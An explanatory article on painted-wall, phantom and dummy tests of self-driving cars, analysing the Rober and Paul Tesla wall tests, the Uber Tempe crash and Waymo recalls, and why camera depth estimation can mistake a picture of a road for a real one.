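# Painted-wall, fake-obstacle and decoy-pedestrian tests of self-driving cars

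## How a car perceives the road, and what a staged test examines

In a staged test of a self-driving car, people place an object or picture in the car's path to see how the car responds. The object may be a wall, a soft child-sized dummy, a projected figure, or something that doesn't belong on a road. The cars range from family models with a feature that steers and brakes while the driver supervises to driverless taxis.

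In the standard example, a car drives itself at 40 mph towards a wall that blocks the lane and is painted to look like the road continuing into the distance. Mark Rober, an engineer and YouTuber, built such a wall to test a Tesla, as Popular Science reported in *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. What would have to happen inside the car for it to stop?

### From the sensors to the brakes

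First, the sensors have to detect light, laser pulses or radio waves coming back from the wall. Software then does two jobs with the signal. It looks for known kinds of object, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which it has learned to recognise from many examples. It also estimates how far away each part of the scene is, and uses those distances to work out which ground ahead is empty, which engineers call free space. A wall across a road belongs to none of the usual categories, so a car that stops for one probably does so because the software found that the free space ended at the wall.

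The software then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds, which is easy for a wall but not for a pedestrian. A planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and a controller turns that plan into steering and brake pressure. Many cars also locate themselves on a detailed stored map, which gives the planner the expected positions of the road edges.

All of this has to happen early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before braking begins and a steady deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with half a second of delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, that distance is about 32 metres, so a car that identifies the wall only at 20 metres will still hit it.

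Not every car keeps these steps in separate pieces of software. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists perception, localisation, planning and control as the usual modules, but also describes end-to-end systems, in which a single model maps sensor inputs directly to control actions. Such a car must still slow down for a wall, but if it fails to, it is harder for an outsider to tell where the error occurred.

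### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so it is the only one of the three main sensors that can read a traffic light or the words on a sign. It does not measure distance. Software has to estimate distance from the image (depth estimation), using cues such as perspective, the apparent size of familiar things, movement between frames, or the difference between images from two cameras mounted side by side. A picture of a road provides some of the same cues.

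Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their return. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, using the shift in frequency of the returning wave. Radar works in the dark and performs well in rain and fog, but it detects shape only coarsely. It reaches farther in a narrow beam than in a wide one. The radars on a 2018 Uber test vehicle, for example, scanned out to 180 metres in a 20-degree beam and 65 metres in a 90-degree beam.

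Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that bounces off a wall 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. A unit on the roof repeats this rapidly in all directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The points trace the surface of the wall, regardless of what is printed on it.

A car with several kinds of sensor has to combine their signals into one estimate of the scene, which engineers call sensor fusion. If, for example, the camera image suggests open road but the lidar returns suggest a flat surface ahead, the software needs a rule for which signal controls the brakes.

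### Where the chain can break

A car can detect an object and still hit it, as the best-documented crash of an automated test vehicle shows. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which was still under development, and an operator was on board to supervise it. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash.

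Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before the impact it placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

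Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before any emergency braking, because it worried about violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely, and by then it could not. The car had earlier had room to stop: 3.9 seconds before impact it was 74 metres away, and a stop from 45 mph within Uber's braking limits takes a little over 40 metres (calculated from the published limits). The last safeguard was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

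Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has reported faults at other stages. In May 2024, one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. The perception software had detected the pole but given it too low a "damage score", evidently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists a low score among the conditions for such a collision, along with a map that lacks a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.

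A few months earlier, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted where a vehicle towed that way would go next.

Planning can fail even when all the earlier steps have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect in which Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, and slow down without stopping. Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) that this second recall covered 3,791 vehicles and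 followed an incident with an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit.

Sometimes a car has too little road left to stop before it hits someone. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica struck a child who came out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Even when braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 4 metres to stop once the brakes engage. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation, it noted that a school was nearby, that it was drop-off time and that several vehicles were double-parked. A planner that slows the car further on such a street shortens its stopping distance, which better sensors cannot do.

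An error in one model also does not always affect how the car drives, so fooling a detector on a laptop is weak evidence of what a car would do. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish a failure of one model, such as a detector that mislabels an image, from a failure of the whole vehicle. They cite work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that fooled a model did not always disturb the driving. The main reason was that the attacks ignored physical facts about the car, including how sharply it can brake or steer and where its sensors sit.

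The NTSB could tell at which stage the faults in the Tempe crash occurred because it had a record of what the software calculated several times a second. Someone who films a test from the roadside can see only whether the car stopped.

### Who is driving

Many cars contain more than one such chain, and which one is running depends on what the driver has switched on. SAE International, an engineering society, maintains the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the level to the feature in use, so the same car can operate at different levels on the same trip.

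At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, despite their names. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, says in *Levels of Automation* that the human must be ready to take over with or without warning. SAE (2021) tells drivers in a one-page chart that they are still driving even with their feet off the pedals. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does the entire driving task within set conditions, as in Waymo's taxis.

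Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is not on the scale, because it operates only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged. The US standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines AEB as a system that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes to avoid or soften it. In cars built from September 2029, AEB will have to work at speeds up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. None of the standard's test procedures involves a wall.

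A test result for one of these systems is weak evidence about another. The systems differ in their sensors and software, and in when they are supposed to act. AEB should intervene only when a crash is close, whereas an automated driving system should have slowed down gently long before. They also differ in whether a human is there to catch their failures. The designers of a driver assistance system expect the driver to stop it from running into a wall, but a driverless taxi has no driver. The Volvo that hit the pedestrian in Tempe had a factory-fitted collision-avoidance system, which was designed to shut off whenever Uber's system was being tested. Even a perfect score for the factory system would have been no evidence of how the car would behave with Uber's system in control.

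### Missed obstacles and false alarms

A car can fail to detect or act on a real object, which is a missed obstacle (a false negative). It can also react to something that is not there or does not matter, such as a shadow or a drifting plastic bag, which is a false alarm (a false positive).

Making missed obstacles rarer tends to make false alarms more common, and vice versa. Suppose the software estimates a probability *p* that a real obstacle lies ahead. Let *M* be the harm of hitting a real obstacle and *F* the harm of braking for nothing. Braking does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever *p* exceeds one per cent, and it will then brake for many shadows. Few systems do this exact calculation, but all have thresholds that serve the same purpose.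 Lowering a threshold catches more real obstacles but produces more false alarms. Only better information, from a better sensor or model, can reduce both errors together.

False alarms can cause crashes, because a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may be hit from behind. Drivers who experience enough of these stops will also switch the system off if they can. Uber's one-second pause was meant to reduce false alarms, but it delayed braking for real hazards.

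For this reason the US standard tests for both errors. A car must stop for dummies and mock vehicles, but it must not brake sharply on its own when driven at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying flat on the road or between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Carmakers and suppliers still objected that the standard's demanding speeds would cause more mistaken braking, as Automotive News reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). They have to pay for compliance, so their forecast is not neutral. An increase is plausible, but its size would have to be measured.

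Most staged scenes test whether a car brakes for an obstacle, but not whether it also brakes when the road is clear. A car that braked for everything would therefore pass every painted-wall test, even though it would be intolerable to ride in.

### Four kinds of staged scene

Some scenes use a picture to hide an obstacle. In the painted-wall test, a wall is painted to look like the road ahead, and the car should stop. If it drives on, it has missed an obstacle, and the first thing to check is its estimate of distance and free space.

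Other scenes use a picture to imitate an obstacle. A projector casts the outline of a person onto the road, or a roadside screen flashes a stop sign for a fraction of a second. Researchers call such an image a phantom when the car treats it as a real object. The car should usually drive on, so braking counts as a false alarm. These scenes test the detector of known objects, which may respond to a shape without checking that it has depth.

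Tests use dummies in place of people because it would be unethical to send a child in front of a moving car. The car should respond to the dummy exactly as it would to a person, so the result depends partly on the dummy's quality. If the dummy reflects radar differently from a human body, or slides along without moving its legs, a failure to brake might be due to the dummy as much as the car. A dummy that emerges late from behind a parked vehicle tests the car's prediction and braking as well as its detection.

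The remaining scenes use real but unfamiliar objects, such as a sofa or a person in an inflatable costume. These may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data used to train the car's model. The detector may have no category for the object or may put it in the wrong one, and the planner still has to choose what the car does. The right choice may be to steer around a mattress, or to keep going if the object is a cardboard box and the car can tell that it is empty.

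## The painted-wall tests of 2025 and their repeats

The painted wall became a well-known test in March 2025, when Mark Rober published a video called *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?* He compared his own Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, with a Lexus that carried a lidar made by Luminar. Hawkins reported in The Verge article *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird* that the video had 10 million views within two days. Some Tesla owners accused Rober of faking the result. Before the end of the month, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, had built his own wall and driven several Teslas at it.

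### Rober's six scenes

Rober put both cars through six scenes, ending with the painted wall. In the first, a child-sized dummy stood in the road, and in the second, a dummy ran out into it. He then repeated the standing-dummy scene in artificial fog, in artificial rain and in front of bright lights imitating oncoming headlamps, according to Overclock3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion*.

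The Tesla passed three of the six tests, while the Lexus stopped every time. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* reported that the Tesla, with Autopilot on, stopped from 40 mph for the standing dummy and detected the running one. Both cars coped with the bright lights, according to TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road*. Glon (2025), in *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test*, reported that the Tesla did not detect the dummy in the fog or the rain.

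The styrofoam wall spanned the full width of the road and carried a picture of the road that, in Glon's view, blended surprisingly well with the landscape. The run took place in clear weather and broad daylight, so nothing obscured the cameras' view. Rober accelerated to 40 mph, switched on Autopilot and went through the wall. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) quotes him saying in the video that this happened "without even a slight tap on the brakes".

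The Tesla's three failures probably did not all have the same cause. In thick fog or heavy rain, little usable light from the dummy reaches the camera, so the software has too little information. At the wall, the cameras had a clear view, but the image was misleading. Better software might therefore pass the wall test and still fail in the fog.

Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* calls the fog and rain scenes more relevant than the painted wall. That is reasonable, since drivers meet bad weather far more often than painted walls. But the results in those scenes depend on how thick Rober made the fog and how much water he sprayed, and any camera or lidar will fail in thick enough fog. Rober's runs suggest that the Lexus could cope with worse conditions than the Tesla, but they don't show how often real weather is bad enough that one car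 would fail and the other wouldn't.

It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the lidar, because the two cars ran different software as well as different sensors. Reports differ on what the Lexus was running. Electrek describes a driver assistance system that used lidar, while Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* describes an autonomous driving system. Singh, in *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, guesses at "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software". For the wall, there is at least a physical reason to credit the lidar, since the picture does not affect it. But the Lexus was a prototype, and a car that a company has prepared for demonstrations may behave differently from one that customers drive every day.

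All six scenes called for a stop, so the scores leave false alarms untested.

### Whether Autopilot was on in time

Some viewers believed Autopilot had been off during the crash. An X account called AI Drivr made this claim, and X users attached a correction, which later disappeared, to Electrek's article about the video. Rober responded by posting what he called the raw footage of the wall run. Hawkins says it shows Autopilot running a few seconds before the crash. According to Electrek, Rober reached about 40 mph, tried to switch the system on by tapping the stalk twice, fumbled the second tap and then succeeded.

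Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) objected that the driver had switched the system on too late, and that even a Tesla with the newest computer would have failed if its driver had accelerated to 40 mph and engaged the system at the last moment.

The distances make this a weak explanation. At 42 mph (18.8 metres per second), a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in just under two seconds. If Autopilot had engaged three seconds before the impact, the car would have been 56 metres from the wall, which is enough room to stop. But "a few seconds" is imprecise, and two seconds would have left almost no margin.

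Some evidence also suggests that the software had not detected the wall. A Tesla's central screen displays objects that the software has detected, and Tesla Oracle itself notes that no obstacle appeared on it. Electrek adds that automatic emergency braking, which does not need Autopilot to be on, did not activate either, but this is weaker evidence because carmakers design emergency braking mainly for vehicles and people. Paul answered the objection most directly, since he had the driving system on during all his runs and got the same result with an older Model Y.

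### The older system and the unidentified hardware

Rober had tested Autopilot rather than Tesla's most capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD cost an extra $8,000 at the time, according to Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*. Tesla's supporters argued that Autopilot had received no updates for years and that FSD would have stopped.

Rober's title added to the confusion by referring to a self-driving car, though Hawkins points out that neither vehicle was one. Some of Rober's critics also confused the two systems. For example, Tesla Oracle's rebuttal describes the run as a test of FSD.

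Hawkins replies that the choice of Autopilot hardly matters if the purpose was to compare cameras with lidar, because FSD uses the same cameras. He adds that FSD might have made the same mistake. This is only partly convincing, because one program may correctly estimate the distance to the wall from the same image where another does not. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025) more cautiously concluded that there was no way to know whether Tesla's latest system would have done better.

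The car's age raised a similar problem. Tesla had two generations of equipment on the road, Hardware 3 and Hardware 4, and the newer one has a more powerful computer and sharper cameras. Tesla Oracle complains that Rober showed neither his car's model year nor its software version, so viewers could not tell which generation he was testing. The complaint is fair, since his result applies to Autopilot on one Model Y and on its own is little evidence about Tesla's other systems.

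### Several takes and a lidar company

Rober switches on Autopilot at 39 mph in the YouTube video but at 42 mph in the footage he posted on X. Hawkins infers from this that Rober filmed more than one take, and considers that normal for a YouTuber with 65 million subscribers.

Choosing which takes to show is normal in entertainment, but an experimenter would have to report every run. The case against the Tesla is stronger than the video suggests if the car failed to brake in several takes, and weaker if it stopped in one that Rober left out. The 3 mph difference matters much less, since it changes the stopping distance by only about 4 metres.

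Hawkins also noticed that the hole in the wall had a suspiciously neat, cartoon-like outline, as though somebody had cut the styrofoam beforehand. This would suggest that Rober expected to drive through the wall, or wanted a good picture if he did. It would not explain why the car didn't brake, because cut lines in the panel would give the cameras more to detect. Hawkins was more troubled that some shots of a phone appeared to have been edited. He could not explain this, and warned that undisclosed editing makes viewers wonder what else has changed.

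Luminar's involvement attracted the most serious accusations. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) objected to the Luminar shirts and stickers throughout the video and reported that Luminar had linked to the video on its corporate website. Luminar later removed it from the site, according to Hawkins. Kevin Paffrath, another YouTuber, alleged that Luminar was paying Rober. According to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, others suggested that Rober had owned Luminar shares or bet against Tesla's. None of these articles offers evidence of a payment or a trade. In the video's notes, Rober thanked Luminar for the use of its vehicle and wrote that "no compensation was given, and this is not a paid promotion".

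Even without a payment, Luminar had an interest in the outcome. It sells lidar, it supplied the winning car, and it had already run its own demonstrations against Teslas. Such an interest can influence which scenes a tester chooses. Fog, rain and a painted wall all favour lidar, and no scene tested something that only a camera can do, such as reading a sign. The overall score of six to three is therefore a poor measure of which car is better. This concern applies less to the failure at the wall, because Paul, who owns a Tesla, reproduced it with a car of the same model.

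### The last 17 frames

The raw footage also shows Autopilot switching off just before the crash. In the post on X that Tangermann quotes, Rober wrote that he did not know why it switched off 17 frames before the impact, and that "my feet weren't touching the brake or gas". Paffrath argued that Rober had disengaged the system himself. Electrek accused Tesla of a "shady practice" in which Autopilot shuts down once a crash is inevitable.

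At 24 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.71 seconds, and at 30 frames a second they last 0.57 seconds. A car travelling at 42 mph covers about 13 metres in the longer time and 11 metres in the shorter. Braking to a stop from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes 25 metres, even with no delay. If the car had begun to brake this hard when Autopilot switched off, it would still have hit the wall at roughly 29 to 32 mph.

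By the time Autopilot switched off, the car should already have been braking and it was too late to stop, so the switch-off did not cause the collision. This would be true even if Rober had turned Autopilot off himself.

The calculation doesn't show why Autopilot switched off. According to Hawkins, Tesla's defenders thought Rober had overridden it with his hands on the steering wheel. Rober's post mentions only his feet, not his hands. Electrek suggests that the software detected the coming collision too late and gave up control instead of braking. The footage fits both explanations, and only the car's log might show which is correct.

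Autopilot had disengaged this late in earlier crashes. In 2022 NHTSA reported on crashes (16, according to Hawkins) in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency found that Autopilot had on average "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact", as quoted by Electrek. Rober's 0.6 to 0.7 seconds is consistent with that finding.

Hawkins says that NHTSA found no evidence that Tesla had designed the system to avoid blame, as many people inferred, and that Tesla still counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within the previous five seconds. A disengagement in the last second would not keep a crash out of that count. Electrek mentions the same rule but remains suspicious, partly because Tesla has had important details of its crash reports to NHTSA redacted. Whatever the motive, a driver who gets control back with 0.6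 seconds left has little time to act.

### Paul's first repeat

About a week after Rober's video, Paul published a test that addressed several of the objections. He used FSD instead of Autopilot and had it on during every attempt (Dnistran, 2025, *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*). He drove on a closed course, stated the hardware and software of each car, and repeated the runs. Singh praises him for recording everything from inside and outside the cars.

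Paul's wall also had a picture of the road printed on it, but he had parked a rental truck behind it. A car that went through the wall would have hit the truck, so the driver had to brake whenever the system did not. A failure in these runs therefore means that the driver judged the car would not stop, and no collision confirmed that judgment.

The first car was a 2022 Model Y with Hardware 3 and FSD version 12.5.4.2. Paul had to brake hard on every run. He judged by the car's screen, which did not show the wall as he approached. Futurism quotes him as saying that when he crept up to the wall, it appeared only once the car was almost touching it. TechEBlog's *Kyle Paul Tesla Cybertruck FSD Mark Rober Fake Wall* gives the distance as a few feet, but either distance is far too short for a car to stop at road speed.

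Even that late detection might not have come from the cameras. In an interview reported by Carscoops, Rober suggested that ultrasonic parking sensors had detected the wall. These sensors use sound to measure short distances, which helps with parking but not with stopping from 40 mph. Rober could be right only if Paul's car, a 2022 model, had them. Tesla was phasing them out around then, and Hawkins dates their removal to 2021.

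Paul then tried a friend's 2025 Cybertruck, which had Hardware 4 and ran FSD version 13.2.8. It stopped on its own on every run. Dnistran notes that the wall appeared on the screen early in the approach. "At no point did I feel like it was going to hit the wall," Paul said, according to PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo*.

The two sets of runs differed in too many ways to confirm Paul's conclusion, which was roughly that Tesla had solved the problem between one generation and the next. The Cybertruck had a different shape, sharper cameras, a faster computer and newer software, which Singh says had recently begun to process the video at full resolution. PetaPixel points out that daylight was fading when the Cybertruck ran, which made the wall stand out more against the scenery, and that Paul's picture was less convincing than Rober's. Any of these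 differences could have helped the Cybertruck.

### Two Model Ys at the same wall

Paul soon removed one of the differences in a second test, which Notebookcheck reported on 29 March 2025. He compared two Model Ys, a 2022 car with Hardware 3 and a 2024 car with Hardware 4. *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* (Thompson, 2025) appears to describe the same test and gives the software versions.

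The 2024 car stopped well before the wall each time. The 2022 car failed all three times. Paul braked on the first two runs, and on the second the software did not register the wall until the car was about a foot away. On the third he let the car continue towards the wall, and it drove through it. That collision supports his earlier judgement that the car would not have stopped without him.

| Test | Car | Hardware | Software | Result at the wall |
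|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y, year not shown | Not shown | Autopilot, version not shown | Drove through |
| Paul, first test | Model Y, 2022 | 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver braked on every run |
| Paul, first test | Cybertruck, 2025 | 4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped on every run |
| Paul, second test | Model Y, 2022 | 3 | FSD 12.6.1 | Driver braked twice, then drove through |
| Paul, second test | Model Y, 2024 | 4 | FSD 13.2.8 (Thompson prints 13.2.80) | Stopped on every run |

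Tesla Oracle had hoped that a Hardware 3 car would do better with a later release of version 12 than the release used in Paul's first test. Dnistran and Singh both expected a later release to make little difference, and in the second test the Hardware 3 car still failed with version 12.6.1.

Since both cars were Model Ys, the Cybertruck's shape can't be the whole explanation for the earlier difference. But the two cars also differed in their cameras, computer and software. Singh suspects that full-resolution video was responsible but says that the cause is "not entirely clear". Testing a Hardware 4 car running version 12 would help to separate these factors. If it drove at the wall without braking, the newer software would be necessary for a stop. If it braked, the sharper cameras or the faster computer would probably be the cause.

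The answer matters to owners. Notebookcheck reports that Hardware 3 was still far more common than Hardware 4 on US roads in March 2025. It also reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised to install newer computers in eligible older cars if they could not run unsupervised FSD satisfactorily. The site took the wall test as a sign that Tesla might have to install them. But a new computer would not make the old cameras' images more detailed. If a Hardware 3 car fails to detect the wall because its images lack detail, it might still fail after the upgrade.

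Paul's results count against the strongest conclusion that people drew from Rober's video, that a car with only cameras cannot detect a painted wall. Two camera-only cars repeatedly detected the wall in Paul's tests. A better picture in better light might still have fooled them, and Paul did not drive them at Rober's wall. He also did not repeat the fog and rain scenes, and Carscoops notes that he did not test FSD with a dummy or in the rain. The newer cars' success at the wall is therefore no evidence that they would have passed the other scenes that Rober's car failed.

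### Newer software and other drivers

Tesla has since replaced the software that Paul tested. Tesla Oracle reports a wide release of FSD version 14.2, and *Episode 571* of the podcast Ride the Lightning reviews a version 14 Lite for Hardware 3 cars. The March 2025 failures are therefore evidence about Hardware 3 with version 12, and owners with newer software can't tell from them whether their cars would fail in the same way or stop.

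Apart from Luminar's prototype, Rober and Paul tested only Teslas with driver assistance, and neither tested a driverless taxi. Glon suspected that many other camera-based systems would also have driven into Rober's wall. That is plausible, because other carmakers' software also has to estimate distance from images, but it was a guess. The difference between Paul's two Model Ys shows how much results can vary even among one company's cars.

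The commentators also disagreed about whether the wall would fool human drivers. Glon hoped it could not, while Singh thought there was a good likelihood that it would fool some, but neither had measured it. Testing this would require sending drivers who did not know about the wall towards one soft enough to drive through, and recording how far away they began to brake.

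## Why a camera can take a picture of a road for a road

A camera does not measure distance, so a grey pixel could show asphalt 120 metres away or grey ink on a wall 60 metres away. Software must use indirect evidence to tell them apart, and a flat picture can copy only some of that evidence.

### How software gets distance from images

On a flat road, more distant ground appears higher in the frame, closer to the horizon. Suppose the camera is *H* metres above the road and has a focal length of *f* pixels (a measure of how much it magnifies). A point on the ground that appears *y* pixels below the horizon is then *Z* = *fH*/*y* metres away. For example, if *f* = 1,000 and *H* = 1.4, a point 28 pixels below the horizon is 50 metres away and a point 14 pixels below it is 100 metres away. The same rule gives the distance to a car or a pedestrian when applied to the point where it touches the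 ground. *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) notes that the rule works for objects of any size but assumes a flat road and a known camera height and tilt.

Software can also work out distance from an object's familiar size, if it recognises the object. Something *S* metres tall that spans *s* pixels is *fS*/*s* metres away, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a car 1.5 metres tall that spans 30 pixels is 50 metres away. Single images contain other distance cues. Parallel lines converge and texture looks finer with distance, near objects hide far ones, and haze makes distant hills paler.

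A moving car can also estimate distances by comparing frames. As it drives forward, nearby points slide quickly outwards across the image while distant points barely move. If the software has a measurement of how far the car travelled between two frames, it can use the points' movement to calculate how far away they are.

Stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side, provides similar evidence even when the car is stopped. A nearby point appears at different places in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, is *Bf*/*Z* pixels, where *B* is the distance between the cameras.

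| Cue | What it depends on | Can a flat picture copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the frame | Distant ground appears closer to the horizon | Yes |
| Familiar size | Distant objects appear smaller | Yes |
| Perspective and texture | Lines converge and detail becomes finer | Yes |
| Shading and haze | Light and contrast change with shape and distance | Yes, if the light on the day matches |
| Motion between frames | Near points move across the image faster than far ones | No |
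| Two overlapping cameras | Near points differ more between the two views | No |

Other signs that the road is a picture include the wall's edges and shadow, any reflected sunlight, and any mismatch between the printed asphalt and the real asphalt at the wall's foot. How visible these signs are depends on the print and the weather, whereas the errors in motion and stereo follow from geometry and occur even with a perfect print.

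### The painted road approaches too fast

A picture of a road on a wall is correct from only one viewpoint, at some distance *D*₀ from the wall. For a camera at that viewpoint, *H* metres above the road, the line of sight to a point on the road *V* metres away crosses the wall *HD*₀/*V* metres below camera height, so that point has to be printed there. For example, if the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and 60 metres from the wall, a point that should look 120 metres away has to be printed 0.7 metres below camera height.

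The car then drives forward until it is *D* metres from the wall. The ink has not moved, so it now appears *fHD*₀/(*VD*) pixels below the horizon. Putting this into the flat-road rule gives a distance of

*Z* = *D* × *V* / *D*₀.

A real point on the road would be *V* − (*D*₀ − *D*) metres away, because the car would have driven *D*₀ − *D* metres closer to it. With the figures above, the two distances diverge as follows.

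| Car's distance from the wall | Painted point, by the flat-road rule | Real point | Gap between them in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 120 m | 120 m | 0 pixels |
| 50 m | 100 m | 110 m | 1.3 pixels |
| 40 m | 80 m | 100 m | 3.5 pixels |
| 30 m | 60 m | 90 m | 7.8 pixels |
| 20 m | 40 m | 80 m | 17.5 pixels |

The painted point comes two metres closer for every metre the car drives. At 40 mph it seems to approach at 80 mph, and a point painted to look 240 metres away seems to approach at 160 mph. All of these points would reach the car at the same moment, when it hits the wall. When the car is 30 metres from the wall, it will hit it in 1.7 seconds, whereas it would take 5 seconds to reach a real point 90 metres ahead.

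Software can find the time until the car reaches a mark without knowing any distances. It divides how far the mark appears below the horizon by how fast that gap is growing. The result is the same for every mark on a wall but differs from mark to mark on a real road.

In principle, this evidence is available early enough for the car to stop. With a half-second delay, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, slightly harder than in the earlier 32-metre example. At 30 metres from the wall, the flat-road rule puts the painted point 60 metres away, when a real point on the road would be 90 metres away. A car that begins to respond then can just stop before the wall.

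But the evidence that the road is painted is slight while there is still time to act on it. At 40 metres, the painted mark is only 3.5 pixels from where a real one would be, and a bump that tilts the camera by one degree moves the whole image by about 17 pixels. The software has to measure marks against the horizon or one another to remove the effect of the tilt. It also needs marks to follow, and smooth asphalt has few.

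A single frame is even less help. A lane 3.6 metres wide, painted to look 120 metres away, is 1.8 metres wide on the wall. From 30 metres away it spans 60 pixels, so the familiar-size rule gives a distance of 60 metres, as does the flat-road rule. The painted lane lines also continue the real ones straight throughout the approach, if the car stays on course and its camera is at the height the picture was made for. At 30 metres the frame is a consistent image of a real road squeezed to half its length. Only lengths along the road look wrong, so a 3-metre lane dash appears to be 1.5 metres long.

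Stereo cameras can distinguish a painted road from a real one even when the car is stationary. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, every point on a wall 60 metres away has a disparity of 5 pixels between the two images, while a real point 120 metres away has a disparity of 2.5. This difference reveals the wall even from the viewpoint where the picture is otherwise perfect. With cameras only 5 centimetres apart, the disparities are 0.8 and 0.4 pixels, and blur or slight misalignment can hide the difference.

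### What depth networks learn to use

Engineers train a modern depth network on a large set of images until its distance estimates are right, rather than programming these rules into it. The network may end up using any cue that produces accurate estimates. On ordinary roads, height in the frame is nearly always a good guide to distance, so a network that relies on height and does not use motion loses little accuracy in training. Many depth networks cannot use motion at all, because they process one image at a time.

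In 2019 van Dijk and de Croon tested four such networks by pasting cut-out cars into photographs of real roads. The networks could still roughly estimate a car's distance when the researchers moved it up the image without shrinking it, but none changed its estimate when they shrank the car without moving it. The networks were using the car's vertical position in the image, not its apparent size, to estimate distance.

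They also cropped the photographs higher or lower to imitate a tilting camera, and all four networks detected only part of the tilt. In unaltered photographs, the horizon estimated by one network, MonoDepth, moved only 0.6 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. A network like that would be poor at detecting a painted wall, because the difference that would reveal the wall is only a few pixels and an ordinary bump shifts the image by more.

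Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, and the depth map showed both as flat road until a black shadow was added underneath. In further tests, MonoDepth needed a thick, dark lower edge, like the shadow under a car, to detect an object, and a white edge did not work. A well-printed wall has no such edge, because printed asphalt meets real asphalt at its foot. MonoDepth might therefore have treated the wall as more road, though nobody tested this. Van Dijk and de Croon could not tell whether this behavior came from the training images or from the type of network.

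Later networks are much larger and learn from far more images, but they still use cues that a picture can copy. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, a general vision model that was not explicitly trained on three-dimensional structure. The features that mattered most for depth responded to converging lines, to shadows and soft changes of light, and to sudden changes in texture, all of which can be reproduced in print.

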